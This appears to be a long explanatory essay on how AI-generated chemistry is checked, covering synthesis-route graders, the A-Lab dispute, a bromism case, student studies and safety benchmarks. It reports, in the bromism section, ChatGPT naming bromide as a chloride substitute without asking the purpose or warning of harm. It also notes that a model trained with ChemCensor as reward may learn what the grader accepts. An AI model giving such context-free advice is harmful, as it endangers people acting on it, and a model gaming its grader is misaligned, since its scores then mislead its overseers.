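Chemists judged computer-planned synthesis routes in blind tests before language models could write such routes. In *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, Segler, Preuss and Waller (2018) trained neural networks on published reactions and used them to guide a search for routes. In a double-blind test, chemists on average considered the computer's routes equivalent to published ones. In *Computational planning of the synthesis of complex natural products*, Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues (2020) planned routes to harder molecules with a program that uses reaction rules written by experts. Synthesis specialists were largely unable to tell its routes from those of human chemists.

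These tests measured different things, since a chemist may recognise a computer's route and still prefer it. Neither program was a language model, so the results provide little evidence about plans from a chatbot. Both programs build routes from reactions or rules that already have some chemical support, whereas GPT-4 could write down a step that has none.

A computer-generated route that looks as good as a published one may still fail in the laboratory, because only the published route is known to have worked. Suppose that 100 published routes all work, while 30 of 100 computer-generated routes fail for reasons that don't show on paper, such as an intermediate that won't dissolve. Chemists comparing the routes in pairs would have no reason to avoid those 30, and might pick the computer-generated route half the time. The result would be a tie, even though the computer-generated routes work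 only 70% of the time and the published ones always work.

Weak judges also produce ties, since people who guess choose each side about equally often. A tie is more informative if the same judges also reject bad routes, which researchers could test by including some routes with known faults. Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues had better evidence for three of their program's routes, because they ran those routes in the laboratory and obtained the natural products.

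### Model graders after GPT-4

Bran and colleagues argued that the GPT-4 of 2023 failed as a grader because a model that does not understand a problem well enough to solve it cannot grade other solutions either. This explanation may apply less to newer models, which are much better at solving chemistry problems. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which tested models on more than 2,700 questions, the best models outscored the best human chemists on average, though they still failed some basic tasks and were overconfident. Newer models are probably better at grading too, but measuring how much they have improved would require comparing them with chemists.

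In Synthegy, a system built partly by the ChemCrow team, conventional software generates the routes, and the model only scores how well each one fits a chemist's request, such as building a certain ring early. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' scores with scores from scripts written for each request. GPT-4o mini, a small model, did no better than chance even on short routes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best and was the only model to make real progress on the hardest target, whose routes had up to 50 reactions. On long routes, models tended to lump reactions together or lose track of where a reaction belonged in the sequence.

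The earlier comparison was with scripts, but a later version of the work, published in *Matter* in 2026, compared the system with chemists. According to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation*, which has been updated since 2025, the system matched independent expert chemists on 71% of judgements about strategy. How good this is depends on the number of options. If each judgement was a choice between two routes, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa would be (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42. It also depends on how often chemists agree with one another, because a model cannot match all of them when they disagree.

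The chemists and the model were also judging each route's strategy rather than whether its reactions work. A route can form the ring early, as requested, and fail at the next step. The same limit applies to *Synthelite* (2025), another route planner, where up to 83% of the proposed routes satisfied the user's request.

AlchemyBench (2025) compared a model grader with human experts on materials science recipes and reported strong statistical agreement. This is more encouraging than the ChemCrow result, but the two are hard to compare directly because the recipes, models and marking criteria all differ. A model grader can also agree closely with experts on average scores and still miss a few errors that would ruin an experiment.

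Microsoft's QFANG (2025) writes laboratory procedures for a given reaction. Its developers measured how closely its text resembled recorded procedures and also used a model grader designed to account for the chemistry. Text similarity is a poor test of a procedure because changing "25 °C" to "250 °C" adds only one character, and two correct descriptions of the same work-up may share few words. A grader that accounts for the chemistry could in principle judge both cases correctly, but its scores can replace a chemist's only if chemists have checked them.

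### Grading by precedent

ChemCensor, from the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, grades answers by searching past reactions instead of relying on a grader's opinion. Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues designed it for single-step retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to the substances that could make it in one reaction (*When Single Answer Is Not Enough*, 2026). Under the usual benchmark, an answer is correct only if it matches the starting materials in the recorded reaction, even if others would work.

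ChemCensor first separates the part of the molecule that changes from the groups that must survive the reaction. It then searches reactions from US patents from 1976 to 2016 for the same change in the presence of the same groups. The score runs from 0, for no supporting precedent, to 5, and rises as the match covers more of the structure around the reacting atoms. In one example, a reaction that had to leave two sensitive groups intact scored 1, with supporting precedents from two patents, one for each group.

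To grade a model, Zagribelnyy and colleagues average the scores of its first K different suggestions for each molecule:

CC@K = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score K) / K

Repeated suggestions do not count and missing ones score 0, so a model cannot raise its average by repeating one safe answer. If K is 5 and a model offers three different reactions that score 4, 2 and 0, its average is (4 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5, or 1.2.

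The score covers precedent from the chemist's checklist and, in part, whether the reaction leaves the molecule's other functional groups unchanged. It does not cover quantities, temperature, work-up or hazards. A sound reaction discovered after 2016 may score 0, and a reaction with good precedent can still fail on a new molecule. Expert chemists vetted the 100 new molecules in the main test set and drew up a theoretical route to each. This supports the choice of molecules, but it does not show that chemists would agree with the scores.

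Scores are also harder to interpret when developers train on the measure they use for testing. Zagribelnyy and colleagues used ChemCensor to select 6.4 million reactions, trained their own model on them, and found that it beat general-purpose models on ChemCensor scores. They also trained one version with ChemCensor scores as a reward. *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis* continues this approach with about 45.6 million reactions. The model may well have learned better chemistry, but some of its advantage could come from learning what ChemCensor accepts. Chemists who had no part in the training could settle this by judging a sample of the answers blind.

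### Running the reaction forwards

Another automated check runs the proposed starting materials through a program that predicts reaction products, to test whether the target is among them. *Rachel* (2026), a system in which a general-purpose language model plans whole routes, used two such programs. Both programs ranked the target in their top ten predictions for 57.4% of Rachel's steps. The figure was only 71.7% for the reference routes in an established benchmark, which were taken from patents.

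If all the reference steps work, the check wrongly rejects 28.3% of good steps. It may also pass some bad steps, so the true share of good steps in Rachel's routes could be above or below 57.4%. Suppose Rachel's steps are about as easy to predict as the reference steps. If the check never passes a bad step, the share of good ones is 57.4 / 71.7, or 80%. If it passes 40% of bad steps, the share is (57.4 − 40) / (71.7 − 40), or 55%. We can't tell which estimate is closer without knowing how often bad steps pass. On 24 routes to a second set of molecules, both programs supported only 67 of 308 steps, either because the chemistry was worse or because it was rare in the programs' training data.

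Chemists can judge a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), chemists reviewed 63 places where a language model proposed to split a molecule. They found 90.5% of the places plausible but only 73.0% of the reasoning sound, so in at least 11 cases the model chose a plausible place for a bad reason. Errors typically began when the model misread the molecule's structure, for example by putting a chlorine atom in the wrong position. A program that checks only the proposed reaction would miss faulty reasoning, which could mislead a chemist who applies it to another molecule.

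Developers now often combine several checks. *Solvent* (2026) compares recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on multi-step routes and accepts a route only if every step passes two separate plausibility tests. It describes these tests as a practical assessment and leaves feasibility to be determined in the laboratory.

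## Checking a chemical claim by experiment: the A-Lab dispute

Running a reaction is the strongest check in chemistry because some faults in a synthesis plan appear only then. But the reaction produces a powder or a liquid that someone still has to identify.

Identifying a reaction's product can be hard. Bran and colleagues identified ChemCrow's DEET by its mass, which can't distinguish it from the compound with the methyl group one position further round the ring. A chemist can rule out that compound by knowing that the methyl group started in the right place and that the reaction doesn't move it. Experts also misidentify compounds. Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019), in *Author Correction*, amended a *Nature* paper about a synthesis robot guided by machine learning because they had misidentified one compound.

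A much larger dispute began in November 2023, over a robotic laboratory called A-Lab.

### How A-Lab worked

Gerbrand Ceder, Yan Zeng and their team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built A-Lab to make inorganic powders with little human help. The 2026 review *From prediction to realization* explains that such a system is needed because AI has identified millions of inorganic structures that should be stable, but researchers have made only several hundred of them.

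*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab chose and tested its recipes. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. The recipes came from specialised models trained on 33,343 published procedures, not from chatbots, and the models worked largely by analogy. For the phosphate MgNi(PO₃)₄, the first recipe combined the most common published sources of each element. For the second, the software found a similar barium compound in the literature and replaced its barium source with nickel oxide. Another model proposed the temperature.

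Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. One program identified the compounds in the sample, and a second checked the result and estimated how much of each was present. If the target made up half of the sample or less, A-Lab tried other recipes.

The team originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%, according to Chemistry World (2024). A-Lab made two more after the researchers intervened.

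### Reading an X-ray pattern

Atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers mostly cancel out, but at certain angles they reinforce one another and produce a peak. Bragg's law gives the first such angle for each spacing:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance over which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Instruments plot the peaks against 2θ, the total angle through which the beam turns. The position of each peak gives a value of d, and its height depends on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

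To identify a powder, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates its diffraction pattern and adjusts details such as the spacings until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This is called Rietveld refinement. An extra peak in the measured pattern suggests that the sample contains something else, and a missing one counts against the proposed structure.

A-Lab automated this step too. According to the supplement from Szymanski and colleagues, the fitting program learned from just eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. The team tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. Together, A-Lab's targets contained 33 elements, often four or five in one compound.

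Even a good fit doesn't prove that a proposed structure is correct, because different structures can give the same pattern, and a structure with more adjustable quantities can fit better just because it is more flexible. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that anyone claiming a new material must also show that known materials don't explain the pattern equally well.

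### One compound from claim to objection

Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two targets that needed human help. The robots failed to make it, so the researchers ground the powder again, reheated it and reported success.

The Materials Project had predicted an ordered crystal, in which magnesium and nickel atoms each have fixed positions. Chemists already knew of a disordered version, in which the two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. An X-ray pattern can distinguish them. In the ordered crystal, layers whose only metal is magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are half nickel, so the structure repeats every two layers, or 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With copper X-rays, which have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms:

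sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) = 0.183

This gives a θ of about 10.6°, so the ordered crystal should have a peak at a 2θ of about 21.1°. In the disordered version, every layer is a quarter nickel on average, so the structure repeats after a single layer and the peak at 21.1° disappears.

Leeman and colleagues found no peak there. They also noticed that the structure file the A-Lab team used for its fit had the metals mixed at random, although the team's paper reported the ordered compound.

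The repeat distance in the crystal is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and it falls almost in proportion to the share of nickel. The A-Lab sample's 4.203 ångströms implies about 26% nickel, very close to the 25% in Mg₃NiO₄. The sample therefore seems to have had the right elements in the right proportions, but it probably belonged to a family of mixed oxides that chemists had studied for decades.

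Samples made entirely by the robots had the same problem. The ordered form of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ should produce a very strong peak at 17.9°, which the measured pattern lacks.

### The wider objection

An X-ray pattern sometimes cannot show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. The target Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ contains tin and antimony, whose atoms have 50 and 51 electrons, so its ordered and disordered forms have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the data with the known disordered form and some tin oxide, and preferred this explanation because it didn't require a new material. Their argument doesn't rule out the ordered form, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to have made it.

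In other cases the fit itself was poor. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab fit left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted starting materials and two known compounds. One of the known compounds had the same composition as the target but made up only 21% of the sample by weight.

They examined all 43 reported products, including seven in which the target made up less than half of the sample. Among the other 36, they found at least one of four faults in 35:

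| Fault | Samples affected, of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fit too poor to support the claim | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| Fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| No evidence of order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

The one sample without a marked fault was CaFe₂P₂O₉. Mineralogists described this compound as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

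Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They worked from digitised graphs instead of the original measurements, and they do not claim that their own fits are definitive. This weakens some of their alternative identifications, but it matters less where a large peak is missing, because its absence should still be visible in a digitised graph.

### The reply and the correction

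Ceder replied to the first criticisms in December 2023 with further data supporting the results. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also offered evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. He accepted that a person could fit the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the project, but it doesn't show that the compounds were identified correctly.

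Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in either paper, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication. She agreed with the critics about disorder, and said that for now "a knowledgeable human is needed" to determine what A-Lab had made.

*Nature* later published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "novel" they meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. The correction also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

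The team also refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. One compound dropped out because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. The team upheld 36 of these and found that X-rays alone could not settle the other four. The corrected success rate is therefore 36 of 57, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 samples as in the critics' table.)

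The two sides' success counts now exaggerate their disagreement about the powders, because each side defines success differently. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains either the ordered form or a partly disordered one. Leeman and colleagues do not consider a disordered form that chemists already knew to be a discovery. The same powder can therefore count as a made target without being a discovery. The review by A-Lab's makers supports at least 90% of the reported successes if success means making something with the target's composition and basic structure. The critics accept none of them as new ordered materials.

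It is still unclear whether A-Lab made anything new to science. The corrected supplement covers 42 compounds that A-Lab or its researchers had reported making, including the inconclusive ones. For 38 of them, it lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound. The remaining four are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, and Leeman and colleagues had objected to the evidence for each. They considered three of the fits too poor to mean anything. The calculated pattern of the fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate that contains no calcium. Measuring the sample's composition could show whether the crystals contain calcium at all.

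### When the reaction fails

A failed reaction is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the recipe may be wrong even if the compound can exist. By the team's corrected count, only 30% of A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, although 63% of the targets eventually formed. Anyone who gave up after one recipe would often have wrongly concluded that the target could not be made.

CaFe₂P₂O₉ took several attempts to make. The first four recipes gave glassy samples at 1,100 °C and the wrong phosphates at 800 °C. A fifth set of ingredients did no better. A sixth avoided one of the unwanted phosphates and, at 1,000 °C, gave a sample that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

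Szymanski and colleagues attributed 11 of the 17 final failures to slow reactions, which more heat or grinding might overcome. When they tried this by hand, it worked for two of the 11. In three other cases, they suspected that the calculations had wrongly predicted a stable compound. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing both the chemistry and the weaknesses of the calculations.

### Language-model proposals at the bench

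Chemists have also tested suggestions from language models. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis*, trained Meta's Llama 2 on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions to create a model called Chemma. They used Chemma to find conditions for a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which uses palladium to join two carbon atoms. Here it joined an aromatic ring to a ring containing nitrogen, using a combination of starting materials that nobody had reported.

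The chemists proposed the first conditions from their own knowledge. Chemma then suggested what to try next, the chemists ran the experiment, and the result informed the next suggestion. After a round of experiments, the team retrained the model on the new data. Within 15 runs they had found a suitable solvent and ligand, a molecule that binds to the palladium and alters how it reacts. The isolated yield was 67%, meaning the purified product weighed 67% of the maximum the starting materials could have produced.

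An isolated yield is much better evidence than a high score for a plan, because it shows that the conditions work. It is weaker evidence of the model's contribution, since the chemists supplied the starting conditions, ran the experiments, and might have found the same solvent and ligand in 15 runs without Chemma. A fairer test would give a second group of chemists the same reaction and number of runs but no model, and repeat this for several reactions. In Chemistry World's *LLMs could rewrite how AIs predict reactions and plan syntheses*, chemists welcomed the approach, though some warned against depending on such models "unthinkingly".

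Products like Chemma's are usually easier to identify than A-Lab's. As Latturner explained, changing the composition of a molecular compound changes its crystal structure and properties in obvious ways. In an inorganic solid, one metal can replace some of another while the overall structure stays the same.

Newer systems also write the robot's instructions. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a researcher's goal into commands for an automated workstation and checks its own work for errors. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the system still needs an expert involved.

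### What a non-specialist could have checked

A careful non-specialist could have found some of A-Lab's problems. The published graphs show the measured and calculated patterns together, so anyone who knows what the lines mean can see a tall measured peak that is missing from the calculated pattern. Most of the other checks require training. Someone who searched for "Mg₃NiO₄" could easily miss a 1992 paper on the same composition, because the paper uses the general formula NiₚMg₁₋ₚO, which becomes Mg₃NiO₄ when p is 0.25 and every subscript is multiplied by four. A non-specialist also wouldn't know that a peak should appear at 21.1°, or which known compounds might form from the same ingredients.

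Repeating the experiments takes equipment as well as knowledge. A-Lab has three robot arms, four furnaces and an X-ray diffractometer. Each furnace holds eight samples, but at the programmed heating rates, a sample that needs 900 °C spends about seven hours in the furnace before it starts to cool. People still refill the powders, clean the sample holders and deal with breakdowns, which interrupted about 3.9% of operations over a year and a half.

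Interpreting the results took longer than producing them. The robots ran 353 experiments in 17 days. Seven chemists submitted their critique to a journal two months after the A-Lab paper appeared, and it still lacked new fits for some of the disputed samples.

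## Non-specialists following chemical advice: students, laboratory novices and a bromide poisoning

People who follow chemical advice at home rarely have anyone to recheck the result, whereas A-Lab's critics could reanalyse its powders using the team's published measurements. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT.

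### Three months without table salt

The man was 60 and had studied nutrition in college. He had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, was bad for his health, and was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months.

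He then went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness, and at first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. The physicians gave him fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic drug. As he improved, he was able to tell them about the experiment. He went home after three weeks and was still stable without the drug two weeks later.

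Bromide poisoning, called bromism, may have caused up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. The US Food and Drug Administration removed these products between 1975 and 1989, so physicians now see the condition much less often.

### How bromide passed for chloride

The first blood tests seemed to show that a man who was avoiding chloride had too much of it.

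| Blood test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 141 mmol/L | Normal |
| Chloride | 126 mmol/L | High (normal range 98 to 108) |
| Bicarbonate | 36 mmol/L | High |
| Anion gap | −21 mmol/L | Negative, though it is usually positive |
| Phosphate | Below 1 mg/dL | Low (normal range 2.5 to 4.5) |
| Bromide (separate test) | 1,700 mg/L | Over 200 times the top of the reference range |

The anion gap is a simple check on whether the electrical charges in the blood add up:

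anion gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate)

Sodium carries a positive charge, and chloride and bicarbonate carry negative ones. The formula leaves out more negative charge than positive, so the result is usually above zero, often around 10. Here it was 141 − (126 + 36), or −21. A result this far below zero suggests that one of the measurements is wrong.

The hospital measured chloride with an ion-selective electrode, a sensor that responds to chloride ions but also to bromide, which has the same charge and similar chemistry. As a rough estimate, if the man's true anion gap was 10, his chloride and bromide together came to 141 − 36 − 10, or 95 mmol/L. The bromide test found 21 mmol/L, leaving about 74 mmol/L of chloride, well below normal. For the chloride reading to be 126, each bromide ion would have had to register as about two and a half chloride ions.

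The size of the error varies. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea* gives a rule of thumb that 5 units of bromide add 20 to the chloride reading. For this patient, the rule gives a corrected chloride of only 42 mmol/L, which is implausibly low. A second method of measurement is a better check than a correction factor. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) describes another patient with bromism, for whom a colour-based test gave a lower chloride reading than the electrode had.

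The physicians treating the 60-year-old considered several causes, including heavy metals, and called poison control. The negative anion gap and normal sodium made them suspect a false chloride reading. Normal results for salicylate (the substance aspirin turns into) and blood fats ruled out two other explanations, leaving bromism as the most likely. The separate bromide test used mass spectrometry, which can tell bromide from chloride. The patient later mentioned recent acne, unsteadiness and excessive thirst, which also fitted bromism.

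Someone without medical training who believed the first report would have concluded that the man still had too much chloride. That conclusion could have encouraged the man to continue the experiment.

### A substitution that depends on the use

Eichenberger and colleagues did not have the man's chat log, so nobody can know exactly what ChatGPT told him. Based on the dates, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought this probably referred to another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

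Bromide can replace chloride in some settings. Some people disinfect hot tubs with products based on sodium bromide instead of chlorine, and a chemist may choose a bromine compound because the chlorine version reacts too slowly. But replacing chloride with bromide in food is dangerous, because bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the nervous system. A reader who is told that bromide can replace chloride will notice this danger only by asking which use the advice is meant for.

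This kind of ignorance differs from that of the GPQA outsiders, who mostly answered wrongly even with web access. The danger of eating sodium bromide is easy to look up, but someone who searches for chloride substitutes may find only a list and not learn of the danger unless they think to search for it.

Checking the source might not have helped either. *Bromide of Sodium*, an 1871 medical note on treating epilepsy, describes the compound as tasting very like common salt and suggests using it instead of salt on bread, butter and eggs. A reader who missed that the note was about epilepsy could take it as support for the man's plan. *Sodium versus Potassium Salts* reports that by 1890 a Dr Laborde was protesting against the assumption that related salts are interchangeable.

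Cutting out chloride also made the bromide more dangerous, because the kidneys handle the two in much the same way and retain more bromide when chloride is scarce. Physicians once used this effect deliberately. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) reports that patients who ate less table salt needed only half as much bromide. Doctors treat bromism with salt water to help flush the bromide out.

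The man could not have relied on how he felt, because bromide accumulates slowly and the first few days could seem like a success. Half of a dose remains in the body after roughly 10 to 12 days. With a 12-day half-life, someone who takes the same amount every day eventually carries about 17 days' worth (12 / ln 2 = 17.3). By the time his symptoms were severe, they had also impaired his ability to interpret them, and he believed his neighbour was poisoning him.

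Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by referring the publication to its terms, which say that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating health conditions and that users should not rely on the output alone. A user who doesn't realise that the intended use matters is unlikely to learn it from a general warning. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the company also said it was working to train its products to suggest seeking professional advice. This seems more useful than a warning, since a pharmacist would probably ask why anyone wanted to replace chloride.

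The case became known because the man fell seriously ill. It shows that a person can act on this kind of mistake for months, but we cannot tell from one case how often people get similar answers or how many of them reject the advice.

### Students looking for mistakes

Students are easier to study than people experimenting at home because their instructors know the right answers. *Metacognition and Critical Thinking* (Exintaris, Karunaratne and Yuriev, 2023) describes a workshop in which first-year university students practised solving chemistry problems and criticised faulty solutions written by ChatGPT. The students found mistakes "to varying degrees", and the researchers concluded that new students probably need guidance to learn to find them.

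An invented gas problem shows why some mistakes are easier to find than others. One mole of gas at 25 °C and normal atmospheric pressure fills about 24.5 litres. If a worked solution uses 25 for the temperature instead of converting it to 298 kelvin, it gives about 2 litres, and many students would notice. If the gas was collected over water and the solution ignores the water vapour mixed in with it, the answer is only about 3% too high, and a student has to picture the apparatus to see what is missing.

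Monash University advises teachers running this kind of activity to have students criticise the answers in groups and then reflect individually. Group work makes individual ability harder to measure, because one student can find the error for the whole group. A workshop that uses only faulty solutions also cannot show how often students would reject correct ones.

*Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026) had the opposite limitation. Physics students asked AI models to solve a problem and then judged the solutions, all 20 of which were correct. No student accepted a solution as valid after the first reading, 12 of them because they had difficulty following the mathematics. Students who couldn't follow a solution were withholding judgement more than claiming to have found an error, so this is not quite a false alarm rate of 100%. Students who had solved at least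 part of the problem themselves examined the physics and mathematics directly.

Ratings of accuracy also depend on what students already know. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students generally rated ChatGPT's answers as less accurate than sample solutions, although they rated the language equally good. Students who considered themselves less expert saw a smaller difference in accuracy between the two.

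Graduate students sometimes seem to miss errors too. *Large Language Models for Education* (2025) tested ChemTAsk, a chatbot that answers questions about course material. Fourteen of the 17 students who completed the survey had used it, and they generally thought its answers were correct. The researchers had found errors in some answers and concluded that students had not always recognised them. That seems likely, but the survey asked about the answers in general, so a student who had caught several mistakes could still rightly call a mostly accurate chatbot "generally correct".

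Students seem to catch some kinds of error more easily than others. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that they noticed invented references and false facts, and argues that they miss flawed reasoning because finding it takes expertise. The finding rests on what students reported. It is harder to show from such reports that students miss flawed reasoning, because they can't report errors they never noticed.

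Checking whether a reference exists takes little knowledge of chemistry, but checking whether it supports the claim takes more. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a study by Sevryugina and Vargas in which students in an advanced chemistry course checked references from a chatbot. Only about half of the references were real and correctly cited. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes an assignment designed to address the same problem.

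Lavinda asks students to make these two checks separately. In an exercise for students planning health careers, they question a chatbot about carrageenan, a thickener in some protein shakes. They start by asking whether it is harmful and end by asking the chatbot to confirm its own references. They then look up every reference themselves. Their situation is close to that of someone with a question about table salt, although the paper examines the exercise, not how well the students did.

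Other classroom studies report what students found but don't count what they missed. Coe College's *Large Language Model (LLM) and Generative Pre-trained Transformer (GPT) References*, a reading list for chemistry teachers, summarises two of them. In the study by Pence and colleagues, students assessed AI systems on tasks that included titration data and found mathematical errors. Guo and Lee found that an exercise with ChatGPT made introductory students more confident in analysing information, but some wrote poor comments and had trouble validating sources.

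### Asking ChatGPT to check the work

A student who cannot find an error in their results might ask a chatbot to look for one. In July 2026, Lavinda tested the free version of ChatGPT on results from an organic chemistry experiment. She gave it one correct set of results and five sets that each contained a planted error. In each conversation, she first asked for an ordinary evaluation, then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, and finally asked for a line-by-line check.

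ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first. After the remark about the teaching assistant, it found the other two, which concerned the amount of oxidant and the scale of the experiment.

In the scale case, ChatGPT recognised the problem with the units but kept the limiting ingredient from the faulty calculation. The limiting ingredient is the one that runs out first, which limits how much product can form. Suppose a reaction uses equal amounts of an alcohol and an oxidant, and a student has 10 millimoles of alcohol and 12 of oxidant. The alcohol is limiting, but if the student writes 100 millimoles of alcohol by mistake, the oxidant appears to be. Correcting the 100 to 10 makes the alcohol limiting again. A student who corrected only the scale would have missed ChatGPT's mistake about the limiting ingredient.

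Telling ChatGPT every time that something is wrong is not a reliable solution, because it also raised speculative concerns about the correct results, although it calculated their yield correctly. The two misses out of five show that ChatGPT can overlook a basic mistake when asked to evaluate results. They are not a general error rate, because the test was small, Lavinda marked the responses herself knowing which errors she had planted, and some versions changed more than one detail.

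### Answers that only researchers graded

In much of the research on chatbots in chemistry classes, researchers grade the answers themselves rather than asking students to check them. This shows how often there is an error to find. Yik and Dood (2024), for example, assessed the accuracy and sophistication of ChatGPT-3.5's explanations of organic reaction mechanisms, the step-by-step accounts of which bonds break and form (as described in *NANOGPT*, 2025). They found plausible explanations with slight errors, which should be hard for students to catch, but they did not measure whether students caught them.

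These error rates also go out of date quickly. In a 2023 study summarised by Coe College, ChatGPT scored at most 37% on chemistry questions in each of two formats. Morbidoni and colleagues (2026) compared models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 on 345 school and university questions and found clear improvement. Calculation errors were common, especially in equilibrium problems and in balancing reactions that transfer electrons, but GPT-5 made far fewer of them.

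Models have improved so much that some teachers who want a chatbot to make mistakes now have to induce them. Chen and Ratanalert (2025), in *Development of an MEB Novice Chatbot to Improve Chemical Engineering Critical Thinking*, built a chatbot on GPT-4o to act as a confused student whose work real students could criticise. With access to the course materials, it answered about 90% of questions correctly, above their target of about 70%. Telling it that it sometimes made mistakes did not lower its accuracy enough, so they listed specific misconceptions in its instructions, and it still scored about 80%.

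One of these misconceptions is that volume is conserved. Mixing 50 millilitres of ethanol with 50 of water gives about 96 millilitres because the molecules pack together more closely, although the masses do add up. A student who knows only the arithmetic will accept an answer of 100 millilitres. The chatbot also had instructions to sound confident and defend its answers even when they were wrong, so students could not use its tone to spot errors.

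### Hazards missing from laboratory advice

A correct answer to a chemistry problem can still leave out a hazard. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests models on 765 multiple-choice questions, based on the categories in US workplace safety rules, and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. Human experts checked the multiple-choice questions. The later version covers 19 models, including four that can interpret images.

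The models did much worse on the scenarios than on the multiple-choice questions. None exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying the hazards in a scenario. If a model had an independent 70% chance of finding each of five hazards, it would give the user a complete list only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

Such gaps are hard to notice because instructions that are correct separately can be dangerous together. Bleach kills mould and an acidic cleaner removes limescale, but someone who uses one straight after the other in a small bathroom may breathe in chlorine gas. Checking the instructions for each product separately will not reveal this danger.

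In the first version of *LabSafety Bench*, GPT-4o outscored the human participants, who answered the questions themselves and did not check GPT-4o's answers. The tested models are older than those now in use, and newer ones may identify more hazards.

Araújo and Saúde (2024) found similar weaknesses in complete teaching activities. They asked ChatGPT to design the five compulsory laboratory activities in a Portuguese chemistry course for 16- and 17-year-olds. The instructions were clear but had shortcomings in safety and sustainability. The study did not test whether pupils would have noticed these shortcomings.

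### A trial with laboratory novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. They assigned 153 people to work with either mid-2025 models or the internet alone. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial measured completion and did not test whether participants could recognise wrong advice.

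### The missing test of lay people

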